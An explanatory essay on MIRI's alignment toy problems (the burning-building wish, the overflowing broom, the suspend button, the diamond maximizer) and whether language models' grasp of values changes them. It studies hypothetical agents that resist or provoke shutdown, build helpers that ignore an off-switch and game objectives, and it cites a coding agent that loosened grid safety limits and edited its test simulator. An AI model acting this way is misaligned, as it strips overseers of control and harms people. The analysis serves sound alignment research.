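# Whether language models' grasp of human values undercut MIRI's toy problems about specifying them

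## What is the dispute about?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence system to pursue what the people who build and use it intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, long used simple stories to explain why it expected this to be hard. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a device that gets your mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. Later examples included an enchanted broom that floods a workshop while filling a cauldron, and the puzzle of how to program a computer to make as much diamond as possible. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that answers, when asked, that an explosion is a terrible way to rescue someone.

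The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that year that GPT-4 had largely solved a problem these stories presented as hard, that of telling good outcomes from bad ones. People at MIRI answered that they had always expected a clever machine to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting its motivation right. Part of the dispute is historical, about what MIRI had described as difficult. The other part is technical and would matter even if MIRI had written nothing on the subject. It concerns how much of the alignment problem is solved if a machine can reliably tell people which outcomes are good.

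### MIRI and its toy problems

Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Nate Soares later became its executive director and then its president, and Rob Bensinger handled much of its public communication. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with risks to human survival. In 2013 it turned to "agent foundations", mathematical research on how an ideal goal-directed system would reason, and in 2017 to more engineering-heavy work. It started to scale back alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, according to MIRI (2024), and from 2023 moved towards governance research and raising public awareness. The cutback began before GPT-4 came out, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 made MIRI abandon its old problems.

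A toy problem is a task simplified to isolate one difficulty. In a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares explained that its researchers chose such tasks by looking for things they could not do "even if the challenge were far simpler". His example was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play perfectly on an unlimited computer. It would lay out the tree of every legal continuation, then work backwards from the finished games to find the winning moves. Nobody could run that program, and a computer did not beat the world champion until 1997, but Shannon understood what playing chess involves, which Poe had not. Soares reasoned that more hardware will not help if you cannot say how you would do a task even with a computer the size of Jupiter, because you are missing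 a concept.

MIRI therefore worked on problems that nobody could solve even by brute force, and set aside those that were solvable in principle and lacked only a practical method. From the first group, it chose problems that mathematicians could already make progress on, that ordinary AI research seemed unlikely to solve, and that people could not safely leave to a machine.

Soares classed answering questions in plain language as solvable in principle, given an indestructible box that poses the questions and scores the answers. With unlimited computing power, a program could try every hypothesis about the box and learn to score well. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the surest way to get a high score might be to break it open and change the score. By this classification, a machine that answers ethical questions well was never a conceptual mystery, provided somebody could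 supply the scores, but it is much less obvious where trustworthy scores for questions of value would come from.

The method also has a limit, which Soares partly conceded. He wrote that researchers could probably have got quite far with neural networks without any formal understanding of probability theory. So engineers might reach a solution by trial and error even if nobody can write one down. Soares still wanted the theory for safety, because he thought trial and error would not give enough confidence in a system smarter than its makers before the first real test.

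### Knowing, reporting and being motivated

Suppose a supermarket offers a program that orders a household's weekly groceries. From past orders and messages, the program has learned that one family likes fresh vegetables, has about £90 to spend, and must avoid peanuts because the daughter is allergic. It *knows* what the family wants, in the thin sense that it holds the information in a form it can use. It also *reports* what the family wants truthfully, including the need to avoid peanuts, when someone asks in its chat window. But the supermarket built it to pick whichever basket earns the store the most profit, and it uses the family's wishes only to predict which baskets will be returned. Those wishes do not *motivate* the program, if motivation means what a system's choices are actually directed at. None of this requires the program to be conscious or to have feelings.

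Suppose a grocery store's program is tuned to fill a family's delivery basket for profit, while a chat window gives truthful answers about what the family would want. In most weeks nobody could tell that the program was choosing for profit, because a family that finds unwanted peanuts in its delivery closes its account, so the profitable basket is also the one the family wants. If the store locked its customers into a contract they couldn't leave, the program would fill the basket with whatever had the best margin, even though it had the same knowledge and still gave truthful answers in the chat window. Knowledge doesn't guarantee truthful answers either. If the store had tuned the chat window for profit too, the answers might have started to overpraise the expensive cheese. Barnett's case rests on the answers, because people can use a machine's open statements about which outcomes are good,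 whatever its own choices are directed at.

The rule by which the program ranks outcomes, here profit, is its *objective function*. Everything it represents about the world, from prices and stock to the daughter's allergy, is its *world-model*. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk Soares gave at Google in 2017, combines the two in one line: look through the available actions *a* and choose one for which E[*U* | *a*] is high. *U* is the objective function. E stands for the expected value, which the program works out by using its world-model to predict what each action would lead to. (Soares wrote "sorta-argmax" for the choosing, since no real program has time to check every action.)

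Engineers can improve the predictions indefinitely without changing *U*. Soares was answering people who thought that a machine clever enough to understand English would simply do what its instructions meant. He said that such a machine may learn a great deal about human language and concepts, but that this knowledge would not necessarily "leak out" and alter the objective. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction between predictions and objective, and likens it to David Hume's gap between what *is* and what *ought* to be.

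If the grocery program wrongly predicts that the family will eat fish, the fish comes back, profit falls, and the lower profit signals that the prediction needs revising. A wrong objective produces no such signal, because the program's results are scored against that same objective and the score can be high. Soares thought this made mistaken goals more dangerous than false beliefs, which at least tend to make a system less effective at whatever it is doing.

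### How a language model is made

In MIRI's toy problems, somebody writes down the objective function, but nobody writes one down for a language model's choices. Its developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers and a vast store of text, most of it written by people. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every fragment of text that could come next. If it gave the real next fragment probability *p*, the penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is near 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. Gradient descent then repeatedly adjusts the numbers to lower the penalty across an enormous quantity of text. To predict how an online discussion of a child's peanut allergy continues, it helps to represent what parents fear and what they would consider reckless. The world-model therefore comes to include a good deal of information about human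 wishes without anyone listing them.

At this stage the model continues text but does not dependably answer questions or follow instructions. A second round of training makes it more dependable at both. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. Developers can also have a model judge answers against a written list of principles.

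The broom in the cauldron story runs a program whose objective is a line of code, which the program consults whenever it acts. Scores shape a language model during training, but the finished model contains no line that states its goal, so people have to observe its behaviour or examine its insides to find out what its choices are directed at. Soares did not assume that every future system would resemble the broom. In the 2017 talk that MIRI published, he called it hopeless to specify by hand everything people value, and thought it plausible that a system could learn the concept. If a system learns it, people don't have to list their values by hand, but they no longer know exactly what the system has in place of that list.

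### Outer and inner alignment

Many alignment researchers now divide the problem this way. *Outer alignment* concerns whether the objective that designers choose ranks outcomes the way people would want. The supermarket fails here because its designers chose profit. *Inner alignment* concerns whether the trained system's choices are directed at the objective the designers used. Suppose the supermarket trains a new program on baskets that families rated highly, and those baskets happened to be full of store-brand goods. A program that favours store-brand goods would do about as well in training as one that favours what families like. The designers might not find out which they had until the store launched its own peanut butter and families disliked it.

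Soares illustrated the inner kind of failure, before he had that name for it, with human evolution. Natural selection favoured brains by a single criterion, genetic fitness, but produced creatures who care about love, beauty and good food. Those things went along with fitness on the ancestral savannah, but people value them directly, as their use of birth control shows. By default, he expected gradient descent on a system whose workings nobody understands to produce a similar result, with a goal that tracks the intended one in training and departs from it when new options appear.

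In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that human evolution and the training of language models differ in an important way. Humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so natural selection could not have directed their motives at it. Language models acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, from human text. Carlsmith accepts that a model can have these concepts without being motivated by them, but he thinks that acquiring them early makes them more likely to structure its motives. His argument weakens the analogy with evolution, but it does not show how much more likely a good result is.

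The terms "outer" and "inner" alignment came into use around 2019, after the 2007 essay and the 2017 talk. MIRI's own phrases were "value specification" and "value identification", and Soares and Fallenstein's technical research agenda for MIRI, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has a section on value specification. When Barnett described the burning-building story as a case of outer alignment, Yudkowsky called the distinction "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian". Barnett replied that he meant it only as a label for the difficulty of stating precisely what you want. The label is convenient, but applying it to the old stories can prejudge the historical question by assuming that they are about choosing an objective.

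### The dispute in dates

- 2007: Yudkowsky publishes the essay about the burning building.
- September 2013: Bensinger publishes an essay arguing that a superintelligent machine could understand its makers' wishes perfectly and have no motive to carry them out.
- 2015 to 2017: MIRI's researchers restate the difficulties as technical problems, in Soares's post on method, on Arbital (a website with reference pages on alignment) and in the Google talk.
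- April 2023: A month after the release of GPT-4, Barnett posts a comment on the internet forum LessWrong, arguing that MIRI should now think alignment somewhat easier than it had.
- October 2023: Barnett expands the comment into an essay.
- May 2024: Yudkowsky adds a note to the top of his 2007 essay. He rejects the reading on which he or MIRI had predicted that superintelligent machines would struggle to understand human values. The essay's point, he writes, was the complexity of what such a machine would have to *want*.
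- October 2024: Barnett answers beneath the essay that he never attributed that prediction to MIRI, and that his claim concerned value identification. Yudkowsky replies that even a perfect evaluator of outcomes would leave alignment too hard, because nobody knows how to get an AI to "point at anything".

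## What goes wrong in the stories of the burning building and the cauldron?

In both stories, someone uses a powerful machine to get something ordinary but describes what they want too narrowly. The burning building shows how much a short description leaves out. In the cauldron story, the machine also keeps working after the job looks finished, so a small omission can do a lot of damage.

### The Outcome Pump

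The Outcome Pump in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. If it is connected to a coin and set to heads, the owner will see heads. The owner can also assign each outcome a probability of triggering a reset. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds move from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. These probabilities act as an objective function. The pump isn't an AI, as Yudkowsky stresses in a 2024 note. It has no mind, and nothing in it favours one route to an outcome over another.

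Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you use a wheelchair, so you can't go in after her. You can't give the pump instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. You hold up a photograph of her head and shoulders, have the software identify the rest of her body as whatever is attached to them, and enter her distance from the centre of the building. The greater the distance, the lower the chance of a reset. Then the gas main explodes. The blast throws her body into the air and away from what used to be the centre of the building, so the outcome scores very well on the measure you entered.

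The pump also has an emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the owner presses it is almost certain to reset, which ought to exclude outcomes that would upset the owner badly enough. In the story, a burning beam falls on the owner and kills them as they reach for the button. The safeguard did not exclude this future because the owner died before pressing the button.

Suppose you had thought of explosions and ruled out any future that scatters the building's materials over too large a volume. Then your mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck instead. Yudkowsky next drafts a longer wish, modelled on a project that tried to write wishes without loopholes. It defines "mother" and forbids exploding the building, crumbling the walls so that the building no longer has an outside, and waiting until the fire is out for a rescue worker to bring out the body. Each clause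 records your verdict on one particular future. Continuing this way would lead to a table of verdicts on every possible future, which nobody could write, just as nobody could program chess by listing a move for every position.

People don't keep such a table in their heads either. You have no stored rule against blowing up a building with your mother inside. You foresee that she would die and reject the idea, usually before noticing you had it. You wanted her to go on living, and her distance from the building was a stand-in for that. You also wanted her unburned, not too frightened, and back among her friends. Yudkowsky then asks which trade-offs you would accept to save her, such as the death of the family dog if it had run to fetch a fireman, the death of a convicted murderer, or the loss of every copy of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor. He grants that some finite description would cover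 every judgement you would make, because your brain is finite, but it could still be very long, so he concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

That conclusion depends on how powerful the device is. If only two things could happen in the next ten minutes, a fireman carrying her out or nobody coming, the device would pick the right one by maximising her distance from the centre. Yudkowsky allows for this by setting apart genies that are neither very powerful nor very intelligent. A short wish becomes more dangerous the more futures the device can bring about.

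Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to work out how much information a safe wish would need. In their model, a designer has a true ranking of outcomes, and a very capable agent maximises a stand-in for it. They ask how many bits about the true ranking the stand-in must carry to keep results above a safety threshold. Their lower bound multiplies a factor that grows with the information needed to single out a safe outcome by 1/*p*, where *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any given outcome if it tried. If *p* is one in a million, the designer in effect has to list about a million safe outcomes before one turns out to be within reach.

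Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs an electricity grid's software and scores well when there are few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also edits the simulator meant to test its code. They say the designer can patch either failure after spotting it, but can't list all the possible failures in advance. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might need millions or billions of them.

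This is a good formal version of the endless table of verdicts, and it has the same limitation. The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives the agent no information about the value of any other. But a person who has learned that explosions are bad for mothers doesn't need to learn it again for each building. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which knowledge carries over within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the amount of information required would still be prohibitive, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally hard to reach. Even in that version, though, learning about one group gives no information about another. The result is therefore a bigger problem for designers who must list their verdicts than for a judge, human or machine, who can recognise a bad outcome of a kind never seen before.

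### The broom's objective

In *AI Alignment*, the slides for a talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky (2016) used a scene from Disney's film *Fantasia*, and Soares used it again at Google the next year. Mickey Mouse, a sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, but the broom keeps pouring after the cauldron is full, and the workshop floods. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, an essay from September 2026, Schneier and Raghavan discuss the scene alongside the case of an AI agent that got somebody into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

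In the talks Mickey has written a program for the broom. It follows the "sorta-argmax" rule from MIRI's 2017 transcript and looks for an action *a* with a high E[*U* | *a*]. (The 2016 slides have a plain "argmax", meaning the best action of all.) Mickey's *U* is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. He might have written down a good deal more:

| What happens | Broom's objective | Fuller human objective |
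|---|---|---|
| Cauldron full | 1 | 1 |
| Cauldron empty | 0 | 0 |
| Workshop flooded | no term | −10 |
| It's funny | no term | +0.2 |
| Someone gets killed | no term | −1,000,000 |
| "… and a whole lot more" | no term | many terms |

The figures aren't meant seriously (a death lowers the score by only 1,000 on the 2016 slides), and Yudkowsky told his audience that people are too inconsistent to have a real function of this kind. The last row serves the same purpose as the dog and the Bach fugue in the earlier essay.

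Soares separated two difficulties in the cauldron story. The objective Mickey wrote leaves out things he cares about, and the program pushes the expected score as high as it can.

The omissions don't always cause problems by themselves. MIRI's *AI Alignment*, the transcript of the Stanford talk, explains that if the broom could only fill the cauldron or leave it empty, it would do what Mickey wanted, because its objective and his both rank a full cauldron above an empty one. The two objectives favor different actions when the broom has more options, such as emptying another bucket into a cauldron that is already full.

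Mickey's objective gives a full cauldron a score of 1, with nothing extra for overflowing or for each bucket. The program keeps going because it maximises its *expected* score, and it is never quite certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a slow leak, or "full" might require water slightly above the brim. If the broom is 99.9% sure, any action that makes it 99.99% sure still raises its expected score. Soares concluded that maximising expected value makes a limited goal open-ended.

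### One more bucket

Suppose the cauldron is full with probability 0.999 and there is no risk of a flood. Another bucket would raise the first probability to 0.9999 and the probability of a flood to 0.05. Under the broom's objective the bucket is worth

0.9999 − 0.999 = +0.0009

and the program pours. Under the human objective, counting only the cauldron and the flood, it is worth

0.0009 − (0.05 × 10) = 0.0009 − 0.5 = −0.4991.

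The loss is about 550 times the gain. Under the human objective, the bucket would be worth pouring only if the risk of a flood were below 0.0009/10, or nine in 100,000.

If Mickey fixes only one of the two difficulties, by adding a flood term to the objective, the program rejects this bucket. But it still has 0.0009 to gain, so it keeps searching for another way to get it. It might weld the workshop door shut so that nobody can knock the cauldron over, since the new objective has no term for the door. At Stanford, Yudkowsky called this the nearest unblocked strategy. He imagined an AI whose objective is to produce smiles and that works out that heroin would do it. When the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs, the next-best plan is to alter people's brains so that they make their own opiates.

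If Mickey instead leaves flooding out of the broom's goal and has the broom stop once it is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, the floor stays dry in this example, but only because the broom happens to use a harmless method. A broom that could reach 99.9% by diverting a river through the workshop would also stop there, but Mickey would be under water. Stopping early limits how far the broom goes beyond the task, but it doesn't make the broom choose an acceptable way of doing the task.

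MIRI's transcript describes two attempts to replace the missing terms with one general penalty for changing the world more than necessary, and both have flaws. The first counts how many things in the agent's world-model an action affects. This works until the agent learns that, through gravity, every movement affects every particle, after which all actions carry the same penalty. The second measures how far everything ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An agent with this penalty could cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient still died, to keep the death statistics the same. It could also rearrange the atmosphere as it liked, because the weather is chaotic and the molecules would have ended up somewhere else anyway.

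*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models how much harm a missing term can do. In the model, a person cares about several features of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another. The paper proves that if the robot's improvements converge, every feature its objective leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted feature were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that is included. The paper also gives the exact conditions under which the person's true utility falls below any given level, provided the neglected feature can itself fall far enough.

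Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but the system's objective includes only the first two. None of the four amounts can fall below zero, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system increases revenue and engagement together, the total at first rises, reaching 20 when all four are at 5. Anyone who stopped testing there would think the objective was a good one. After that the total falls to 14.1, lower than at the start, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The system's own score rises the whole way, from 2 to 14.1.

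These failures depend on the features competing. A full cauldron and a dry floor don't compete for the first twenty buckets, and Mickey's short objective works well until the broom is pursuing the last tenth of a percent of probability that the cauldron is full. This suggests limiting how hard a system optimises, and Marklund and colleagues have a result that supports doing so. They put a weight on the stand-in objective and a penalty on straying from the behaviour of an agent that has no information, which in their model is useless but harmless. However little information the stand-in is allowed to carry, there is some stand-in and some weight with which the agent does better than that baseline, given a mild condition on the baseline behaviours. The theorem shows that such a weight exists but doesn't give a designer a way to find it for a real system.

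### The suspend button

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found that the person can end up better off by revising the robot's objective as things change. This only works if the robot lets people revise its objective, or at least switch it off. Mickey tries to stop his broom and ends up with many more, which Soares thought realistic. A stopped broom can't raise the probability of a full cauldron, so a capable enough program finds that avoiding shutdown scores well, even without a survival instinct. Extra brooms also raise that probability by serving as backups.

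An obvious fix is to make the objective depend on a suspend button. Until somebody presses the button, the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron. After that, it scores 1 for being suspended and nothing for the cauldron. Soares pointed out that "suspended" may have loopholes, since the broom could set up another agent to keep pouring and then shut itself down.

Even with an airtight definition, the broom has an incentive to influence whether anyone presses the button. Suppose it can fill the cauldron with probability 0.999 and can suspend itself without fail. A press is then worth 1 and no press is worth 0.999, so the broom does better by pressing the button, or by alarming Mickey into pressing it. If suspension works only nine times in ten, a press is worth 0.9, and the broom does better by keeping Mickey away. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), the paper behind this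 part of the talk, proved both results for an agent that can influence the button by giving up some utility. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the sacrifice is worthwhile to prevent a press, and if the reward is too high, it is worthwhile to cause one.

The next version tries to make the two cases exactly equal. With the button on, the broom receives its score for being suspended plus a correction, θ:

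θ = (best expected score from normal operation) − (best expected score from suspension).

With values of 0.999 and 1, θ is −0.001, and the broom's expected utility is 0.999 whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by using resources to press the button or guard it.

The correction also removes any reason to keep the button working. Suppose the broom can build a helper that ignores the button. With the helper, the chance of a full cauldron rises to 0.9999, but pressing the button stops everything with a probability of only 0.2. The correction becomes 0.9999 − 0.2 = 0.7999, so a press is worth 0.2 + 0.7999 = 0.9999. Building the helper therefore gains the broom 0.0009 whether or not the button is pressed, and the loss of control does not reduce that gain. Until somebody presses the button, such an agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody would. Soares and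 colleagues proved that it makes this trade however small the gain and however great the loss of control.

That also gives the agent a strange incentive to get itself suspended when it has bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, it expects a score of 5. If it first builds an arm that presses its suspend button whenever the coin lands tails, it expects 10, because it counts only the cases in which the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin has landed heads. An agent that can't reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive whenever it has bad luck, so that people press the button for it.

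At Stanford, Yudkowsky described one more attempt, which looks for a plan that is the best choice given how likely that same plan makes a button press. Often no such plan exists. Soares and colleagues also had little hope for adding penalties for deception or for blocking the button, which they compared to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns the bread. They meant the button as a toy problem about correction in general, not as a proposal for real machines. Their paper sets five conditions for solving it: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no incentive to prevent a press, has no incentive to cause one, builds only agents that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its normal objective.

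*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes the problem more precise. It proves that if an agent maximises the discounted sum of its rewards over time, no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a class of settings where the agent can tamper with its own rewards. The paper instead proposes several separate objectives in a fixed order of priority.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a different approach. His agent can refuse any correction without penalty, so it never gains by making an effort to block one. For each action, the agent receives the reward it would have expected if it had refused correction, plus a small bonus for accepting. The broom's best choice is then to carry water in the ordinary way and stop when asked. The 2025 proof doesn't cover this construction, because the new reward depends only on the current action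 and not on a sum over the future. Hudson reports that it meets four of the five conditions, with an extension for the one about building other agents. The method requires that every way of disabling the correction channel reduce the agent's reward at least slightly. Soares's 2017 description of the state of the art as primitive is no longer quite fair, although Hudson's evidence comes from theorems, simple grid worlds and an experiment with prompts.

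### What knowing people's preferences would change

If the broom had a world-model that contained the whole right-hand column of the table, down to "a whole lot more", it could predict that a flood would horrify Mickey. But like the grocery program, it would still choose by its old objective, and the extra bucket would still score 0.0009 higher. Soares and colleagues added in 2015 that an agent may be intelligent enough to realise that its programmers meant to give it a different objective, but letting them make the change will still score badly by the objective it has.

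The knowledge becomes useful when somebody extracts it from the world-model and applies it. It could fill in the missing rows, a task that defeated the owner of the Outcome Pump. It could also help define suspension by settling whether a broom halfway up the stairs should put its buckets down first, and whether a helper that is still pouring counts. Supplying these terms doesn't by itself change which objective the program uses or how hard it searches. A better definition of suspension also would not fix the version with θ, because the correction cancels the value of being able to stop.

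If the program used a complete objective, hard maximising would do no harm. The search that chose the extra bucket would reject it at −0.4991, along with the welded door. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also take it that better optimisation serves people when the objective covers everything they care about. So maximising is dangerous because of errors in the objective, and a system that knows human preferences well could remove many of them. The remaining errors matter more as the search gets stronger. An objective might be right about nearly everything but give +3 to one bizarre arrangement of the workshop that deserves −10. A weak broom would probably never find that arrangement, but a powerful one would go straight for it, because a full cauldron and a good joke together score only 1.2.

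Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that arguments of this kind tend to assume agents with almost no concern for what people want. An emphatic request to stop is evidence that something is going badly wrong, and an agent that gives human preferences even moderate weight would have reason to comply. He compares such an agent to his dog, which would rather eat the revolting thing it has found in the street but drops it when told to. The dog is far from perfectly obedient, but Thorstad is confident that "he will not eat me". This is a fair objection to treating the suspend-button theorems as a forecast, because they concern agents with particular kinds of objective and don't show that a real system will have one. But the dog complies because it gives the request some weight, and a broom could predict Mickey's wishes without giving them any.

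## What was the diamond maximizer for, and do learned concepts solve it?

In the stories of the burning building and the cauldron, people want something complicated and describe it too briefly. This might suggest that alignment is hard only because human values are complicated. You could test this by giving a machine a goal with no human values in it and seeing whether the difficulty disappears. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) chose such a goal and asked how to write a program that would turn as much of the universe into diamond as physics allows.

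### Diamonds and strawberries

Diamond is easy to define. Each carbon atom in it is bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is any atom with six protons in its nucleus. The program's score is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this arrangement over the history of the universe. An early version of the page had each atom bonded to three others, until a reader asked whether it should be four. Carbon atoms in graphite have three such bonds, so a program that worked perfectly under that definition would have made graphite instead of diamond.

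With the right number in place, the goal has none of the omissions that ruined the wish made to the Outcome Pump. The programmer also gets a computer of any finite size, so the program can be as inefficient as Shannon's plan for perfect chess. Yudkowsky wrote that the problem was still extremely hard. He concluded that alignment is difficult for reasons beyond the complexity of value, the thesis that human values have no short description.

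Some of the remaining difficulty arises because the program is part of the world it is changing. It could wreck its own hardware, it has to build helpers that share its goal, and it may meet other agents that can predict what it will do. Yudkowsky therefore described a simpler version in which the computer is separate from the physical world and there are no similar agents. He thought the main difficulty left was *ontology identification*, which means tying a goal to the right things in a world-model when you don't know in advance what form the model will take. An ontology is the set of basic things that a world-model contains, such as atoms, fields or people. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, commented that he doubted this was much easier than the problem people care about.

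The strawberry task, a companion puzzle with a modest goal, is to get a very capable AI to put one strawberry on a plate without causing a catastrophe. Another Arbital page, *identify goal concept*, distinguishes conveying that you want a real strawberry, not a plastic one that looks the same on a webcam, from keeping the AI from mugging someone to get it. The task therefore combines the diamond problem with the broom problem of getting an AI to do a small job and then stop.

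Yudkowsky also has a harder version, in which the AI must produce two strawberries that are identical at the cellular level, though not necessarily the molecular level, and then do nothing else. Only a powerful system could copy the cells. If it made the strawberries and then stopped, its makers would have shown that they can both direct and limit it. The requirement to do nothing else is strange, though, because the atoms for the strawberries have to come from somewhere, and a machine that cared about people might fail the test because it wouldn't do nothing while they were dying.

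### Why AIXI can't count diamonds

AIXI is an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. It requires unlimited computing power, which no real computer has, so it is a good test of whether computing power alone would be enough to build a diamond maximizer. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes what happens when somebody tries to make AIXI pursue diamonds.

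At each step AIXI takes an action and receives some data, such as an image from a webcam, together with a reward. It considers every computer program that might be producing those inputs in response to its actions. It discards the programs that got past inputs wrong and gives each remaining program *q* a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits. A program that is ten bits longer than another therefore counts for 1/1,024 as much. Leaving aside that AIXI can change its plans as it learns more, it chooses the action *a* with the highest value of

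V(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ) × R(q, a),

where the sum runs over the remaining programs and R(q, a) is the total reward that *q* predicts if AIXI takes that action.

AIXI can always work out R, because the reward is one of the outputs of every program. To make it maximize diamonds, you would replace R(q, a) with D(q, a), the amount of diamond that would exist if the program were right about the world. But nobody knows how to write D. The programs can have any internal structure, and only their outputs have a known meaning, because those have to match the data from the webcam. Even if a program contained a model of the world that was accurate down to the atom, there would be no general rule for finding the carbon in it.

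In an extreme example from Arbital, one of the successful programs might simulate a huge universe in which a very intelligent civilisation evolves and starts predicting AIXI's inputs. To read off the amount of diamond, D would have to find the civilisation and decode its thoughts, and this would work only if someone there had been tracking that amount.

You could instead write a rule that scores the webcam images, since their format is known. AIXI would then try to see pictures of diamonds. It could do that by building a machine that takes over the webcam and shows it nothing else, which is much less work than turning a planet into diamond.

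### When carbon turns out to have parts

The programmers might avoid this by deciding in advance what form every hypothesis will take. Suppose they know chemistry but have never heard of the atomic nucleus, and they build an agent that considers only worlds made of indivisible atoms. The agent's simulations represent each atom as a number for its element (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The programmers can then easily write D as a count of the 6s whose lists contain exactly four other 6s.

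Then this agent, which Arbital calls AIXI-atomic, sees the results of nuclear physics experiments. All its hypotheses describe worlds of indivisible atoms, and the simplest one that fits the results has an enormous computer, itself made of these atoms, that simulates nuclear physics and sends the output to the agent's webcam. AIXI-atomic therefore chooses its actions for their effect on the amount of diamond in the world outside that computer. Its behavior is hard to predict, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds in our world.

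Letting the agent believe in nuclear physics doesn't help if the scoring rule stays the same. Every world without indivisible carbon atoms then gets the same score, *c*, whatever happens in it. If *p* is the probability that the agent still gives to a world with such atoms, the expected score of an action is

p × D(a) + (1 − p) × c.

Suppose *p* is one in a billion. The second term carries nearly all the probability, but it is the same for every action, so it can't affect the choice. The agent therefore picks whichever action would make the most diamond in a world that the agent is almost certain doesn't exist.

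A chemist who learned about protons would instead decide that a carbon atom had always been a nucleus with six protons, and go on liking diamonds. Yudkowsky named this step *utility rebinding* and wrote that nobody had even a candidate formula for it.

A formula would also have to deal with borderline cases such as carbon-14, which has six protons like ordinary carbon but eight neutrons instead of six. It forms the same bonds, but it is heavier and radioactive, so a diamond made of it slowly turns into nitrogen. The definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes carbon-14 because it allows any number of neutrons. Only somebody who already knows about neutrons can write that definition, and a goal written before their discovery would not settle the case.

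Arbital compares this to the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. People may agree on every fact about a chimpanzee's brain and still have to decide how much to care about the animal. So the diamond problem still requires some human judgement, because somebody has to settle the borderline cases that new science raises. The agent could ask its programmers about carbon-14, but it may have trouble identifying them if its goal describes programmers as things made of indivisible carbon atoms.

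A practical agent would face the problem long before it discovered new physics. It would represent an aeroplane as wings for some purposes and as atoms for others, and it might at any time find a more efficient way to represent diamonds. Each such change could break the link between the agent's goal and what the goal was meant to refer to.

A commenter beneath the Arbital page argued that all this arose only from how the example was set up. Nobody, the commenter said, would specify a goal by writing down a model of physics and pointing to part of it. A system has to learn what a diamond or a programmer is, and it can use the same process to relearn this when its model of physics changes. Six months later, the commenter added that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently made the same objection, and that people at MIRI fell back on a subtler justification when pressed. The commenter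 agreed that getting an agent to care about things in the outside world was a real problem, but thought this was a strange way to approach it.

Language models have since supported part of this objection. Nobody gives them a fixed list of basic particles, and they can explain what a proton is, why a carbon-14 diamond is still a diamond, and how a jeweller's idea of a diamond differs from a physicist's. Rebinding no longer looks mysterious as a question about knowledge, but it is still unclear whether a goal would update to match when the knowledge changes.

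### A category the network finds for itself

Yudkowsky had hoped for something like this. On his page, he considers restricting the agent to world-models written in a rich language of objects, causes and categories. The model that best explained the data might then already include diamond, say as category 803,844, in a list that programmers know how to read. They could find the right category by searching for a description, such as things that each bond to four others of the same kind in a tetrahedron. Or they could show the agent labelled pictures and have it look for whatever had caused them.

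In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) gave a reason to expect such categories even in networks that nobody designed to have them. In his example, to predict almost anything about a tree from across a field, you need to know its size, its species and whether it has leaves. You don't need to know where each molecule in its bark is, because random disturbances in the air wipe out that information before it reaches you. Wentworth calls a concept a *natural abstraction* if it sums up all the information about a thing that matters far away from it, more or less regardless of what distance counts as far. A system with limited memory that has to make predictions will tend to use such concepts, because otherwise it would have to keep track of every molecule.

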